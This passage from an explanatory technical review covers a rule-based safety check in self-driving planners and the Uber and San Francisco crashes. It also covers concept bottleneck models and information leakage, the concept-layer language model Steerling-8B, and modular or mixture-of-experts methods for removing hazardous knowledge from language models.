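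Mosaic keeps a rule-based safety check outside both of its planners. At every step, the rule-based planner and the FlowDrive hybrid each propose a path. The check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if everyone else kept the same speed and direction. A scoring formula then selects the best remaining path. If the check rejects both, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

To find out what each part contributed, Le Large and colleagues counted the collisions that were the car's fault in the 1,118 ordinary scenarios:

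| Version | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive hybrid with its original check | 25 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive hybrid with the shared check | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.2 |

The check accounts for the improvement in safety, while having two planners mainly improves the driving in other ways. The original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked about half as hard. Emergency stops occurred in only 0.12% of time steps because one planner usually had a safe path when the other did not. Engineers can also see which path the check rejected and why. Unlike a control barrier function, the check comes with no proof of safety, because other road users may not keep moving as they are.

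That assumption would have worked well in Tempe. The woman was walking across the road, so a check that projected her movement would very likely have predicted the collision, however the software classified her. Two seconds before impact, the car was about 39 metres away, and braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in about 24 metres. But the check would have needed her speed, which Uber's software kept losing. In San Francisco, the same assumption would have failed at first, because the woman there was standing still in the next lane until the Nissan hit her.

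Volvo had fitted the Uber car with an independent check, automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have done. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and it left Volvo's system on.

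A check offers the most protection when it uses different information from the planner. Volvo's system had its own radar and camera, so a labelling error in Uber's software would not have affected it. Mosaic's check reads the same list of objects as its planners, and Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the remaining 16 collisions to errors in that list and to the check's simple forecasts. In San Francisco, the software was no longer tracking the woman once she was under the car, so a check that relied on the software's list of objects would have allowed the pull-over.

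## Models divided into named or removable parts

After the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators could read the list of objects that one stage of the driving software had passed to the next. Designers can build similar divisions into a single neural network. In some models, every decision must pass through a list of concepts that experts named. In others, training gathers knowledge of one subject in a part that the developer can delete.

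### Correcting a concept in a knee X-ray

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input into values for a fixed list of concepts, then uses only those values to reach a decision. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, are features radiologists already use to decide the grade.

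In a toy version with two concepts, the second stage might be

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

If the first stage gives narrowing a value of 2 and bone spurs a value of 3, the grade is 2.4. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its value to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2. The real second stage is a small neural network, but a correction works the same way. An ordinary network has no separate value for bone spurs that she could change.

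The concept model's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and it needed only about a quarter of the training data to match that network. To simulate corrections by doctors, the researchers replaced the model's values for two of the ten concepts with those radiologists had recorded for the same X-rays, and the error fell to about 0.3. Radiologists base the grade on these concepts, so each correction revealed part of the answer. Doctors in a clinic would also sometimes correct a value wrongly.

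Koh and colleagues also trained models to recognise 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The concept model's error rate was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 19.9% compared with 17.5%. The researchers then pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that a species always shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop. On these pictures, the concept model's error rate was 48% and the ordinary network's was 63%.

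Many concept models train both stages together and add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the loss when the concept values differ from the experts' labels. With λ = 1, correcting the concepts in the knee model worked well. With λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Training had put so little weight on the labels that the second stage relied on something other than the named concepts.

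### Values that carry more than their names

Researchers call this leakage. A concept's value leaks if it carries information about the decision that the concept itself does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes this as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the correct decision, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

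Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but the model reached 69%.

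The first stage outputs probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and these probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. The value for "is a 4" roughly followed an image's position along the main direction in which the images differed. That position is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy, so the second stage could use the variation. The researchers had trained the first stage before introducing the odd-or-even task, so training the stages together did not cause this leak.

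In another experiment they left a concept off the list. The correct decision was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had nodes for only two. If both are present the answer is yes, and if neither is present it is no. In the remaining half of cases, everything depends on the missing concept. A random "yes" case and a random "no" case both fall into that half a quarter of the time, and the model can then only guess which is which. The best possible AUC is therefore

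1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The model reached 0.999. Each of its two nodes contained information about the third concept, and either node's value predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Leakage undermines corrections because a radiologist who changes the value for bone spurs also overwrites any other information it carried, so the grade may change for reasons unrelated to spurs. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports a dataset on which standard concept bottlenecks were highly accurate but correcting their concepts was ineffective.

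### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept's probability to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. In the digit experiment, an accurate first stage would then always output no, so the second stage could only guess. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also traces leakage to the use of probabilities. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough rounded values can still reveal a lot about the input, even when the concepts are meaningless and randomly chosen.

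Two other remedies worked less well than their designers hoped. Adding an unnamed node to represent a missing concept failed because the node did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes learned the named concepts. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated failed because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² have a correlation of zero, although x determines x².

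Training the second stage on the experts' true labels seems more promising, because that stage then cannot learn to use leaked information. Koh and colleagues' knee model had a typical error of 0.435 when trained this way, still about as good as the ordinary network. This version also had the lowest error of their three once all ten concepts were corrected. Accuracy fell more for birds, where the error rate rose to 24.0%.

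*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of numbers with a written caption, which a text classifier reads. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. The gain confirms that the classifier responds to the words, but the test was easy because the added concept was the one ranked highest for the right class.

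### Wrong and incomplete concept lists

If designers round the values when a concept is missing, the model loses accuracy, as in the fall from 0.999 to 0.875. If they allow probabilities, the missing information may leak through nodes named for other concepts. They can also add a direct connection from the input to the second stage, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly correct a single concept, because the direct connection may carry it too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes such connections as a direct route for leakage, but notes that removing them can greatly reduce accuracy.

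A model can learn errors from wrong labels. The bird data contained many careless labels, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. This removes random mistakes but gives a false label to any bird that differs from most of its species. A model trained on these labels may learn to report black wings on a white-winged crow. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote makes their results for birds look better than they would be in practice.

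### Language models with a concept layer

Language datasets contain too much text for experts to label by hand, so researchers let other AI systems write and apply the concept lists. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts related to each class of text and used a smaller model to score how well each concept fitted each text. On SST2, a set of film reviews, their classifier reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary model. On three other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the ordinary model's to 0.3 points above it.

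Part of this accuracy may come from class labels leaking into the concept scores. Before training, a program sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept under a class other than the text's correct one. If a negative review praises the acting, a concept such as "strong acting" scores zero because it is listed under the positive class. The node then learns something closer to "strong acting in a favourable review". Without this step, accuracy on SST2 was only 90.1%.

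The largest model of this type is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how programs extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens. A concept layer sits just before the model's output. The score of each possible next token y is an exact sum:

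score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from concepts the model found without labels, ε is the remainder, and W_y holds the output weights for that token. An engineer can read how much each concept added to a token's score and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

It is hard to tell how much accuracy this design loses. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. A version of Steerling trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six tests, far below the 55.4% of Meta's LLaMA3 8B. But the other models differ from Steerling in their data and design, and Madsen and colleagues estimate that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

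A fairer test compared smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer makes performance slightly worse, by an amount that does not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but the trend is uncertain because the layer made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling. They used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

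They also report that concepts account for 88% of the contributions to Steerling's output scores, measured by size. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of the output passes through concepts a person could look up. Training on instructions raised the share to 89%, but the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled, which makes it harder to attribute an output to one or the other.

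Other designs have no fixed list of concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. This avoids the labelling, but someone then has to work out what each dimension represents.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer may want to give a vaccine laboratory a model with detailed knowledge of viruses and give everyone else a model without it. Training two models on different data would work, but it is expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train one model with a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Text about viruses always updates the virus module and only sometimes updates the shared core. To remove the knowledge of viruses, the developer switches off the virus module.

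The first test used children's stories, with certain topics treated as sensitive. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. For a model that had never seen a story about deadlines, the figure was 65%. Much of what a model needs for one topic can evidently be learned from others, so even perfect removal does not eliminate an ability. In a larger test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, removal withstood a small amount of retraining about as well as leaving the data out of training.

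This method has to be in place from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues instead adapt finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026). They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts, runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. For example, if a router runs two experts per token and scores four experts 3.1, 2.4, 0.5 and −1, the top two run with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If an engineer deletes the top expert, the second and third run with weights of 0.87 and 0.13.

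The method, called REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text may change only the new experts and the router, and general text has to manage without the new experts. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to them.
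3. Delete the new experts and clean up what remains with RMU, an existing method that retrains weights so that hazardous text produces useless internal values.
4. Put the new experts back while the model learns to follow instructions, then delete them again before public release.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and general ability with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

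| Model | Hazardous score, original | Experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned up | After instruction training | MMLU, original and cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4, 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0, 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3, 68.7 |

Deleting the experts was not enough by itself. On Qwen3.5, deleting them left about 65% of the model's above-chance score, and the cleanup removed most of what remained.

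### Compared with erasing knowledge by retraining

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine methods that try to erase knowledge by retraining the existing weights. On Qwen3.5, RMU alone lowered the hazardous score to 44.1 with no loss on MMLU. It did less damage than REX but also removed less hazardous knowledge. On Gemma 4, two of the methods removed slightly more than REX.

The difference appeared when the researchers gave every model the same instruction training, with the life-science material removed. On Qwen3.5, the RMU model's hazardous score climbed back from 44.1 to 78.3, while REX's rose only from 32.4 to 42.8. REX had the lowest score of the usable methods on all three models and in a parallel test on cybersecurity.

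But this advantage depends partly on who does the training. REX kept its score low because the hazardous experts were in place during training, absorbed many of the relevant changes and were then removed along with those changes. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 without putting them back, its hazardous score rose to 63.0. That is lower than the 78.8 they got with the same cleanup and no deleted experts, but well above 42.8. Someone who deliberately retrained the model on dangerous material could probably recover more.

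### Checking what a part contains

A module's label needs testing as much as the names of P-NET's pathway nodes do. One test is to delete the module and compare the result with deleting another part of the same size. On Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the hazardous score from 79.4 to 64.3, while removing the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 78.9 on average. Another test is to put the module back. Returning the experts to the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8. These results are strong evidence that the experts hold hazardous knowledge.

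The experts also hold other knowledge. Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, and from 81.7% to 79.0% on all other subjects. The cleanup does not explain this loss, because on Intern-S2 the cleanup alone left the score on these ten subjects at 85.8%, and adding the deletion lowered it to 68.2%. "Biology, including the hazardous parts" would be a more accurate label for the experts, and a medical student using the public model would get worse answers to ordinary biology and health questions.

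The equivalent test for a single concept node is to try to predict the other concepts from its value. If the concepts are independent and the node is pure, the AUC should be close to 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues found values above 0.6 even when the list of concepts was complete. Such tests can detect only what someone thought to look for, and nobody can list everything a node or module might contain. A clean result therefore narrows the possibilities but doesn't prove that the label is right.

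### Reading structure out of an ordinary network

The rival approach is to train a network without such divisions and look for concepts in it afterwards. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a concept, such as bone spurs, from the values inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those values as a few active features at a time, which researchers then try to name. Both work on existing models, and the autoencoder needs no list of concepts beforehand, so it can reveal something no expert thought to include. Some evidence suggests that the approach improves with scale. According to Madsen and colleagues, larger autoencoders recover more and finer features, and Dravid and colleagues found in 2026 that recurring groups of neurons respond more selectively in larger models.

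Madsen and colleagues nevertheless object that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, and that a feature may not correspond to any real step in the computation. They have a commercial interest in the alternative, but Koh and colleagues had found a related weakness in probes when working with knee X-rays. Probes on an ordinary network predicted the ten concepts with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept model. That comparison is from 2020 and covers only simple probes. Leakage also weakens the case for built-in names. For both probes and built-in names, the better evidence comes from changing a value and checking that the output responds as the concept's name implies it should. The two approaches also overlap in practice, because someone still has to interpret Steerling's unnamed concepts after training.
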